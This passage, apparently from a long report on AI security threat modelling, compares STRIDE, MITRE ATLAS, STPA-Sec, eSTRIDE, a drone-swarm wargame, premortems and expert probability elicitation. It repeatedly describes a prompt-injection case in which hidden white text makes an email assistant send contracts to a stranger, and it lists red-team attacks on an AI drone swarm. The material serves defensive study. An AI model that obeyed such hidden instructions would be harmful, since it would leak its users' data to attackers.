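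The procedure ensures that somebody looks at every part the team has drawn, but it examines each part separately, and an attack can span several. The white-type email is a genuine message from a genuine sender, and nobody has altered it on the way, so a team that checks the incoming mail only for spoofing and tampering will find nothing wrong. The problem arises when the assistant acts on the message with an employee's rights, which is elevation of privilege in another part of the diagram. Somebody has to connect the two parts to write the scenario. STRIDE also tends to produce a large number of threats, many of which the team later discards as unimportant.

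The third approach uses a catalogue, such as *ATLAS* (2020), a public list of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE created and still updates. It is arranged by tactics, which are an adversary's goals at each stage of an attack, such as getting access to a model, and it lists techniques for achieving each one. According to EC-Council, which trains security specialists, *ATLAS* contains 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 ways of reducing the danger.

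A workshop can go through the tactics, choose techniques that might work against its own system and join them into a sequence. It doesn't have to invent the white-type trick, which security specialists already know as prompt injection. A catalogue also makes attacks easier to compare. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks without constant supervision, its researchers matched what they saw to techniques in ATLAS and drew the order in which attackers used them. This helped them identify chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on and where one defence can interrupt several attacks.

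But a group working only from a catalogue will miss whatever its editors have not yet added. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) announced that a single project had helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, as part of an effort to cover AI agents and language models better. If EC-Council's total of 170 includes them, more than a quarter of the techniques are recent additions that a workshop using the older edition would not have seen.

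### The War Room

A group can use losses to decide which parts of a system matter and a catalogue to see how somebody might attack those parts. *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in a method for systems such as military drones. The method opens with a guided discussion called the War Room, which is described most fully in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017). The researchers added the discussion because Young and Leveson had presented STPA-Sec as a task for analysts alone, and analysts may misjudge what a system's users care about.

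An analyst leads the workshop, and designers, commanders, operators and maintenance technicians take part. Bakirtzis and colleagues also invite specialists in attacks and in costs. The analyst first gets everyone to agree on what the mission is and what the system contributes to it. The group then goes through the goals, criteria for success, possible reasons for failure and unacceptable outcomes. After that, the analyst challenges people's routines with "what if" questions, such as asking an operator what they would do if the system stopped working mid-mission.

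In the published trial, two commanders, two designers and one analyst discussed a hypothetical reconnaissance mission with a small drone. The commanders defined success as a clear, continuous video of the area, whatever it showed, and failure as missing a real threat. For them, the most serious loss was that of people, equipment or other resources because information was absent or wrong, followed by the loss of secret technology and then the harm a crash might do. Losing the drone itself mattered less because it was small.

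The "what if" questions refined these priorities. The commanders said that without video the mission would fail and they would have to get the information another way, perhaps by sending soldiers. The designers were less worried about losing GPS, because a second navigation system would take over. Carter and colleagues concluded that protecting the integrity of the video should come first.

After the meeting, the analysts turn the record of the discussion into an STPA-Sec model. Horowitz and colleagues published a table for the drone with 19 commands and four ways for each to become unsafe, which makes 76 cells. More than 30 of these only refer to a neighbouring cell, with entries such as "same as left", and two contain only a question mark. The table helps to show where an attack would do harm, but no cell mentions an adversary, so somebody still has to write the attack scenarios.

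The catalogues are useful at this point. Horowitz and colleagues describe a search of public lists of software weaknesses for the components of a drone's flight control system. The search found two reported vulnerabilities in the software of a GPS receiver. An attacker who exploited them could potentially run programs on the flight computer and disrupt everything connected to it. The analyst in the War Room had asked about losing the receiver, and the designers may well have been right that their drone could fly without GPS. But that question did not cover an attacker using the receiver to get into the flight computer.

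Carter and colleagues accept that "what if" questions do not cover everything. They also did not have a second group of analysts study the drone without a War Room, so it is unclear how much the commanders and designers changed the result. The commanders' and designers' contribution is clearest in the ranking of the losses, which an outsider could hardly have guessed.

### Many short threats or a few detailed ones?

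A workshop doesn't have time to write every scenario in full. Under plain STRIDE, the team collects threats first and ranks them afterwards, which Tuma and colleagues call a risk-last approach. They compared it with eSTRIDE, a risk-first version in which the team decides what matters before looking for threats.

An eSTRIDE team adds the valuable assets to the data flow diagram, along with the kind of protection each one needs, how important that protection is, and any assumptions about existing defences. It then follows only the important assets through the system. For the email assistant, the team might decide that the contracts must stay confidential. It would trace them from the company's drive to the outgoing mail and ask about disclosure at each point, without discussing whether a flood of mail could slow the assistant down. It would also skip any part it assumed was already protected,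 which is risky if the assumption is wrong.

The comparison took place in the vehicle industry, where seven specialists with experience in threat analysis studied a phone app that lets drivers and technicians update a vehicle's software. Each team had a facilitator, a security expert and somebody who knew the system, and the risk-first team also had a trainee. After three hours of training, the teams had up to six hours over two days to study the app.

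| | Risk-last (STRIDE) | Risk-first (eSTRIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | 3 | 4 |
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats among the correct ones | 4 | 8 |
| Threats with too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The risk-first team developed the detailed attack scenarios. Both teams noticed, for instance, that the app could reveal information. The risk-first team discussed a feasible way for an attacker to collect the data. The risk-last team wrote: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." Its members agreed this was possible but never discussed how it could happen. Tuma and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if the team had found a realistic attack or a vulnerability behind it, and 15 of the 27 entries did not meet that standard.

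They left those 15 entries out when they calculated precision, so both teams scored 100%. Counting them as failures lowers the risk-last team's precision to 12 out of 27, or 44%. Most of the 15 were low priority, but at least one was a high-priority threat that the other team had worked out properly. The risk-last team also finished about an hour early. The recordings show that a team could analyse one threat thoroughly in about five minutes when it concentrated, so the spare hour would have been enough for around 12 of the 15.

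In the recordings, both teams tended to find their high-priority threats while they were developing a scenario or looking for a vulnerability. Writing out an attack may therefore help people discover important threats, but part of the pattern follows from the scoring, since a threat without a scenario or a vulnerability could not count as correct.

The risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the risk-last team found. But only one team tested each method. The risk-first team had an extra member, the risk-last team's system expert came half an hour late on the last day, and some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, the risk-first method. The lead researcher graded the reports, though industry specialists checked the grades. Tuma and colleagues warn that the way each team worked together may explain some of the differences. The risk-last team also found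 two medium-priority and four low-priority threats that the risk-first team missed, so a company that wants broad coverage would lose some of it by switching to eSTRIDE.

### The drone wargame of March 2026

In all these workshops, people on the defenders' side imagined the attacks, whereas a wargame gives that job to opponents. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the names "red team" and "blue team" to a table-top wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. They complain that red teams for AI now concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the system and the people around it.

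Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) share this concern. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the older practice of red teaming computer systems. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, cite earlier SEI research that criticises generative AI red teams for attacking the model instead of the system and for losing sight of real-world harm. Their wargame tested whether system theory could help attackers as well as defenders.

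The imaginary system was a swarm of drones watching the perimeter of a military base. One human operator told an AI agent what the swarm should do. The agent sent mission commands through a server of software tools, and a flight control system turned them into movements. A computer vision model analyzed the sensor data, and the operator received alerts. The blue team defended this system with STPA-Sec. The red team used a modified form because it had incomplete knowledge of the design.

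| Step | Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Lists those it must prevent | Chooses those it wants to cause |
| Diagram | Draws the control structure | Works out what a system of this kind has to do to prevent losses |
| Unsafe control actions | Finds them in its diagram | Infers them from incomplete knowledge |
| Attacks | Prefers defences that work against many attacks | Prefers attacks that would work on many designs, and notes what it would have to find out first |

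The teams named the same four losses but in a different order. Blue listed death and injury first, then equipment, then the defence of the base, then sensitive information. Red listed information first and the defence of the base second. Their hazards also largely matched, although blue missed the hazard of a drone that nobody can control any longer.

Red then had to work without blue's diagram. It used a design procedure that Walsh and colleagues call Poh's method to work out five responsibilities that the system must fulfil, such as planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising what to report. All five existed somewhere in blue's design. Walsh and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees a system only from outside can still identify its essential tasks and the unsafe commands that go with them. This seems plausible for a patrol drone, whose job is easy to guess, but the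 essential tasks of a general-purpose assistant would be harder to identify.

Three of red's attacks had the same purpose, to prevent an alert when an unidentified person is present:

- Intruders disguise themselves as the base's own forces. Blue had planned electronic identification by visual tags for its people, so the attack failed.
- Intruders wear patterns that cause the vision model to make mistakes. Blue had considered training the model against such patterns and processing the images first. Nobody could tell by discussion whether that would be enough, so the result was a call for practical testing.
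- Intruders create something ambiguous elsewhere, which the drone leaves its route to investigate. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

Red proposed 21 attacks, on targets including the AI models, the sensors, the radio links, the drones' batteries and the operator's attention. Walsh and colleagues report that 20 were relevant and that blue had not anticipated 11. They count 3 as successful, 7 as partly successful and 11 as unsuccessful, and leave open whether red or blue won.

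### How much do the scores mean?

Measured against red's list, blue had a recall of 10 out of 21, or 48%. A team that followed STPA-Sec on its own design failed to foresee about half of the attacks another team came up with. This result does not depend on whether the attacks would have worked, but it does depend on someone judging fairly which attacks blue had anticipated. Blue's true recall could be higher or lower, because red's list omits any attack red did not think of. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many attacks blue listed that red did not, so readers cannot calculate red's recall.

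The 3 successes and 7 partial successes are weaker evidence. Walsh and colleagues mention no flights or simulations, so the participants or organisers presumably decided most outcomes by discussion. They also do not say who the judges were, whether the judges belonged to one of the teams, or how many people played. The totals have no category for undecided attacks, since 3, 7 and 11 add up to 21. Yet the attack with patterns on clothing went to practical testing, so somebody must have classified it under one of the three headings before knowing the result. The totals also include the one irrelevant attack, and the published list names only 20 attacks.

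Walsh and colleagues say that STPA-Sec enables a blue team to anticipate attacks and develop defences. Checking the claim about defences would require knowing which of the anticipated attacks failed, and the totals don't show this. The 11 failed attacks may have included all 10 that the team anticipated, which would mean foresight was decisive. It is also possible that all 11 were surprises and every anticipated attack at least partly succeeded, which would mean foresight was useless. The disguise and the diversion favour the first possibility, but they are only two cases, and the presenters chose them.

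It is also unclear what the red team knew beforehand. Its diversion works only because the drone leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous. The team may have guessed this, deduced it or heard it from the organisers, and only the first two would show that a team can attack a design it has not seen. The players may also have known about published attacks on AI. Their list includes malicious prompts and patterns that fool vision models, both of which the presenters mention in their introduction. Jamming a drone's radio is an even older idea. A specialist would probably have proposed all of these without any form of STPA.

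The method more plausibly helped produce the attacks that exploit how several parts work together, such as overwhelming the one operator with alerts from many drones. By a rough count, three-quarters of the 20 named attacks target something other than an AI model, which fits the presenters' view that STPA-Sec draws a red team's attention to the whole system. But no other red team attacked the same swarm without STPA-Sec, and a group of drone pilots might have produced a similar mix.

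The slides appear to be the only public account of the wargame. SEI (2026) offered a webcast on STPA for AI systems in April 2026, but it was a general introduction.

Blue still learned of 11 attacks it had not considered, a hazard it had overlooked, and a defence it needs to test. A company would need two separate groups to get the same benefit, because people who have just designed the defences are poorly placed to think of the attacks those defences miss. Many companies do not have two groups. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, found that the same people or units often did the work of both teams.

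## Why do groups of experts overlook hazards?

In the drone wargame of March 2026, the defenders followed a careful procedure and still failed to foresee 11 of the red team's 21 attacks. Psychologists have studied several reasons why this happens. People rarely notice a gap in a list, and they think first of whatever they have heard about recently. In meetings, they have to wait for a turn to speak and may hesitate in front of a manager. Most of the experiments used students and everyday problems, so the results apply better to some parts of an AI workshop than to others.

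### Gaps that nobody notices

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches downwards into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree for a car that will not start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of such failures each branch would cause. Some saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the named branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the second group should have given that branch a much larger share.

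| Version of the tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | |
| Without starter, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 23% | 61% |

The last column is the sum of the shares that readers of the full tree gave to the missing branches. Readers of the shortened trees mostly spread those shares over the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the tree omitted the starter, the ignition and vandalism. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

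These people were reading a list, and although a workshop writes its own, many workshops start from a draft. The railway group at Bane NOR received a simplified diagram in advance, which probably made it harder to notice anything the organisers had left out. A missing hazard looks obvious once somebody points it out (psychologists call this hindsight bias), so the group may not realise how easily it could have missed it.

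Layout also affects how important a hazard seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. If a draft for the email assistant has one row for misaddressed mail and two for malicious mail, the group may take malicious mail more seriously for that reason alone.

The usual remedy is guide words such as AS WELL AS, which prompt questions that the diagram does not. The evidence that they help is thin, since Menon and Rainer's robot workshop had no comparison group. *Structured versus non-structured interacting electronic fraud brainstorming in hierarchical audit groups* tested something similar with three-person groups looking for possible fraud. Showing a group's ideas under category headings, instead of in the order people typed them, had no effect on performance. This is only weak evidence against guide words, because headings that sort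 existing ideas are a weaker aid than guide words that prompt new ones. However, guide words are also a list, and a group is unlikely to notice which words are missing from it.

Having participants write down hazards before they see the draft diagram takes little effort. Any hazard they list that has no place in the diagram then reveals a gap.

### What comes to mind first

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called availability. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate how often people die from each of 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed roughly 11 times as many. The researchers traced such errors to how often people encounter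 a cause of death and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid the bias did not help.

The participants at least had all 41 causes in front of them, but in a workshop, a hazard that nobody thinks of never reaches the list. A group that meets a week after a well-publicised prompt injection will probably write several versions of that attack and may forget that the assistant can send the salary file to a supplier with a similar name. AI specialists know more cases than the public does, but their knowledge is also selective. As attendees at Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained, developers publicise their successes and not their failures.

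Since a warning does not work, organisers usually invite people with different experience. An office clerk has seen plenty of misaddressed mail, whereas a security researcher may never have thought about it. This is sensible, but there is little experimental evidence on how many extra hazards a mixed team finds. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, cites a cybersecurity exercise by Faily, Parkin and Lyle (2014) in which people without a technical background could readily contribute. That is a reason to invite them, but it doesn't show that they found hazards the specialists had missed.

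### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, psychologists compare a group with the same number of people working separately. They pool the separate lists and count each idea once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, found 22 such experiments. The people working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other 4, all with groups of two, found no difference.

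In their own first experiment, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes thinking of ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four produced 32 ideas on average, while four boys working alone produced 84. The groups produced 3 good ideas, compared with 13 from the boys working alone. The boys produced fewer ideas when they expected the researchers to pool their work, which suggests that some were relying on the others, but this reliance explained only a small part of the difference between the groups and the boys working alone.

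Diehl and Stroebe suspected that waiting to speak was the main cause. They asked 60 psychology students how Germany could reduce unemployment, and put some of them in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their "group" was speaking. Some had to stay silent while another person's light was on.

| Condition | Had to wait? | Could hear the others? | Ideas from four people |
|---|---|---|---|
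| Group around a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even for people who could not hear anybody else. The differences among the three waiting conditions were not statistically significant. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the main result agrees with the earlier experiments. The groups around the table talked for only 73% of their time, so they did not simply run out of it. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx propose that the delay between having an idea and expressing it makes it harder to think of the next one.

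The obvious remedy is to have people list hazards alone before the discussion. This should also work for AI specialists, because they too have to take turns speaking. But an attack scenario may require one person's knowledge of the mail filter and another's of the assistant's permissions, while a student can suggest a way to reduce unemployment without help. Counting ideas is a poor way to measure the value of combining different people's knowledge.

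Auditors looking for signs of fraud are closer to this situation. Carpenter (2007), in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment*, found that teams ended up with fewer ideas than individual auditors had produced before the session, but more good ones, some of them new. The extra time to think may explain part of the improvement, but the result is still a reason to keep the discussion and put the silent listing before it.

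*A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), a much larger study, reported on 2,614 auditors who listed risks alone, took turns or discussed them openly. The journal has retracted the paper, so it should not influence the choice of procedure.

### Silence in front of experts and managers

A junior engineer may think of a hazard but not mention it because others in the group seem more expert. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment in which Collaros and Anderson (1969) told some participants that everyone else in their group had experience of brainstorming, told others that one unnamed member did, and told the rest nothing about experience. Groups produced the most ideas when nobody believed an expert was present and the fewest when everybody believed the others were experts. Participants who believed their group included at least one expert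 said they felt more inhibited than those who did not.

Diehl and Stroebe offer a second explanation, that people who think they are among experts may consider their own ideas unnecessary. An organiser might help someone who is afraid by reassuring them, but someone who feels unnecessary needs a question that only they can answer, such as what the support desk does when the assistant is down.

People also produce fewer ideas when they expect to be judged. Psychology students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic. Others, who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that other students would watch a recording, produced about 26. In a later experiment, an audience reduced output mainly when students expected to be assessed individually. Under that condition, sets of four students working separately averaged 66 ideas with an audience and 102 without. When students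 expected the researchers to pool their ideas, the averages were 78 with an audience and 82 without. Each average comes from only two sets of students, but these results support collecting unsigned lists when a manager will read them.

No boss in the room could affect these students' careers, so the effect may be stronger in a company. An AI specialist who has spent months working on a safeguard may also find it awkward to tell the safeguard's sponsor how an attacker would get past it.

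### The pull of a detailed story

The previous section gave reasons for writing attacks out in detail, but detail can also make an attack seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The first group's average estimate was 2.2% and the second's was 3.1%, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

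This is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Each group saw only one description, so the result can't be explained the way critics explain similar experiments, where they suspect that participants who see both descriptions take the shorter one to exclude the longer one. Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of analysts gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group gave a 0.47% chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

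Now take the white-type attack on the email assistant. The percentages are illustrations, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A fraudster targets the company this year | 50% |
| The email gets past the spam filter | 80% |
| An employee asks for a summary that includes it | 90% |
| The assistant follows the hidden instruction | 25% |
| The employee approves the outgoing message without looking | 50% |

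The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%. The final event alone, that a stranger receives the contracts this year, must be at least this likely, because it happens whenever all five steps do. Its probability is higher, because a stranger could also get the contracts through a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a wrong address. If those routes add 4 percentage points, the event has a probability of 8.5%, nearly twice that of the sequence. Yet the sequence can feel more likely, because each step explains the next and four of the five have at least an even chance.

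A group that makes this mistake may spend its time on filters for hidden text and overlook the stolen password. To avoid this, the facilitator can write the loss on its own line, have the group judge it before anyone describes how it could happen, and then ask for other routes to the same loss. The group still needs the detailed scenario for the red team.

Asking for counts also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. A workshop could ask specialists to estimate how many of 100 similar companies would have a stranger get the contracts this year, and how many would have it happen through this attack. Counts would probably help specialists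 too to see that the second group is part of the first, although the experiment tested students on a much simpler question.

### What the premortem experiments measured

In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), and Collins's *The premortem* sets out the steps. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person then writes down possible reasons alone. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason is recorded.

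The exercise makes criticism part of the job, so a critic is less likely to seem disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software project said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the project adopted it.

In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein says the experiment found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but Collins points out that it did not show this.

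Several later tests measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to deal with a possible security breach by having users change their email passwords within five days. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group.

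Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure improved idea generation, but the results on their poster cover only the students' confidence and how well they felt they understood the plan. Losing confidence in a weak plan is useful, especially for a team about to release a product, but a team can lose confidence without finding any new hazards.

The better evidence comes from two experiments with professionals that examined the risks themselves. *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) compared ways of running a discussion among 111 auditors from a large accounting firm. Dickinson reports that the auditors identified more and better fraud risks with the premortem than with brainstorming.

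In the other experiment, reported in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A panel then rated the teams' work without knowing which technique each had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The exercise was based on a historical case, and the serious risks that people had overlooked in it served as a small answer key. The premortem teams found more of these too. An engineer who knew the case would have had an advantage, but random assignment to teams makes it less likely that this favoured one technique. The comparison rests on only about 20 teams.

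A workshop on AI security is more like these tasks than like asking students for their opinion of a flu plan, so a premortem seems worth including. It is less clear which part of the premortem helps. Klein's version includes silent writing, and Diehl and Stroebe's results suggest that this helps even when nobody imagines a failure. Some of the premortem's advantage may come from silent writing, unless the brainstorming teams also wrote in silence first.

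EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very favourably, but people who already use a technique may not judge it impartially.

Premortems can also direct attention away from a team's own mistakes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. An AI team might likewise blame skilled attackers and overlook the permissions it gave its assistant. A facilitator can counter this by asking for at least one cause of failure in the team's own design.

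Participants in those studies were also no more likely to act on what they had thought of. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, saw something similar in ten teams on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail, often including its complexity, and 16.7 remedies, but surprisingly few teams then simplified their game.

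## How do experts attach probabilities to scenarios?

A company can rarely defend against every scenario from its workshop, so someone has to judge which ones are likely. Experts who estimate the probability of a whole attack in one guess are prone to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Analysts therefore usually split the scenario into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step, and calculate the probability of the whole scenario from their answers.

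### A chain of conditional probabilities

Suppose criminals attack a small company with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment to unlock them. In a simple version, the attack succeeds only if the criminals complete four steps: get in through software that the company exposes to the internet, run their own program without setting off an alarm, reach the server that holds the backups, and encrypt everything.

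As with the white-type email, each probability after the first is conditional on the success of the earlier steps. An expert who is thinking about the backups has to picture criminals who are already inside and undetected, and who are therefore probably more skilled than the average group that tries. The chance of the whole attack is the product:

P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1–2) × P(step 4, given steps 1–3)

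If one expert gives each step of a four-step scenario a probability of 0.3, the scenario's probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.8%. If another gives each step 0.5, it is 0.0625, or 6.3%. The experts disagree modestly on each step, but their totals differ almost eightfold. Over ten steps, the same disagreement would produce a 165-fold difference.

Such differences can also cancel out. If each expert were the more pessimistic on two of the four steps, both would arrive at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2.3%. But someone who thinks small companies are careless will probably give higher figures at every step, so it would be unwise to rely on the differences cancelling out.

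Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If there are two ways to get in, and each works 30% of the time independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. In the first expert's chain, adding the second way in raises the chance of the whole attack from 0.8% to 1.4%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates yearly loss by multiplying four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Assuming, for illustration, 100 groups, 20 attempts each and damage of €500,000 per success, the first expert's chain gives a yearly loss of €8.1 million and the second's gives €62.5 million.

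The calculation treats every step as either a success or a failure. In practice, an intruder may get in but leave traces that make the next step harder, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for this.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method is a common way to collect such estimates from a group. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This can repeat for several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963.

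Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a manager or a well-known expert. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), repeated rounds reduce artificial disagreement, which arises when people have understood a definition differently or have not thought a question through.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the first stage, experts study the material alone and answer four questions about each unknown quantity:

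1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

For the step in which the criminals reach the backups, an expert using IDEA might give a lowest plausible probability of 20%, a highest of 60%, a best guess of 35%, and 70% confidence that the range contains the truth. A more familiar approach is to ask for a range that contains the truth with 90% certainty, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow. In IDEA, experts choose the range first and then judge how confident they are in it. The analyst has to allow for differences in confidence between experts, since a range that one expert holds with 70% confidence would have to be wider for that expert to hold it with 90%.

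In the second stage, the experts see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage people to question their reasoning, rather than to reach consensus as Delphi studies often do. The experts then make a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines the results mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2016) in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate.

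### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine estimates is to average them, but the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after multiplying the steps together. For the two experts who gave every step 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, averaging each step first gives four steps at 0.4 and a 2.6% chance for the whole attack. Multiplying each expert's steps first gives 0.8% and 6.3%, which average to 3.5%, over a third more.

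The second procedure is better if each expert has a consistent view of how strong attackers are, because it preserves that view. Murray and colleagues do something similar with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times and records the spread of results. For each run, they choose one expert at random and use that expert's ranges for all the factors.

This solves only part of the problem, because the steps themselves can be linked, as well as an expert's estimates of them. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

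The simulation needs the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which differs from the average when the possible values extend much further on one side of it than the other. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, Murray and colleagues use a probability distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an expert estimates that there are at least 10 groups, most likely 20 and at most 90, the average is 30, which is 50% more than the best guess.

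Equal averaging gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to weight experts by how well they perform. The experts answer the real questions and also "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value. They should choose these so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 5% chance of being above the high value, and an even chance of being on either side of the middle value.

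If a well-calibrated expert answers ten seed questions, about one true answer should fall outside the expert's range from low to high. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a very wide range is seldom wrong but not much help. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

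The misses and information scores in the table are illustrative. The calibration scores follow from Cooke's formula, assuming the true answers fall evenly on both sides of the middle value.

| Expert | True answers outside the range, out of 10 | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 78% |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 21% |
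| C | 6 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most certain in a meeting, but has almost no influence on the result. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, and with a minimum of 0.05, C would have no influence.

Seed questions for AI are hard to find. They need known answers, and they have to resemble the real questions, or skill at answering them may not carry over. An analyst could ask about past ransom payments or the test scores of released models, but nobody knows the true answer to questions such as how much a language model helps a criminal write malware. The three panels described below gave every expert equal weight.

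### From test scores to cybercrime

The research organisation SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate criminals' chances of success from an AI system's benchmark results. In a pilot, Murray and colleagues used a scenario in which criminals trick staff at a large company with personalised emails and then install malware, and asked experts about the malware step. Professional forecasters had estimated that this step had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts estimated the chance if the criminals had a language model, given the hardest puzzle that the model could solve. The five puzzles used came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

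Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who misunderstood what they were estimating. The participants worked online for two hours in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. The table shows the revised estimates, which for the three hardest puzzles come from three people in group A and two in group B.

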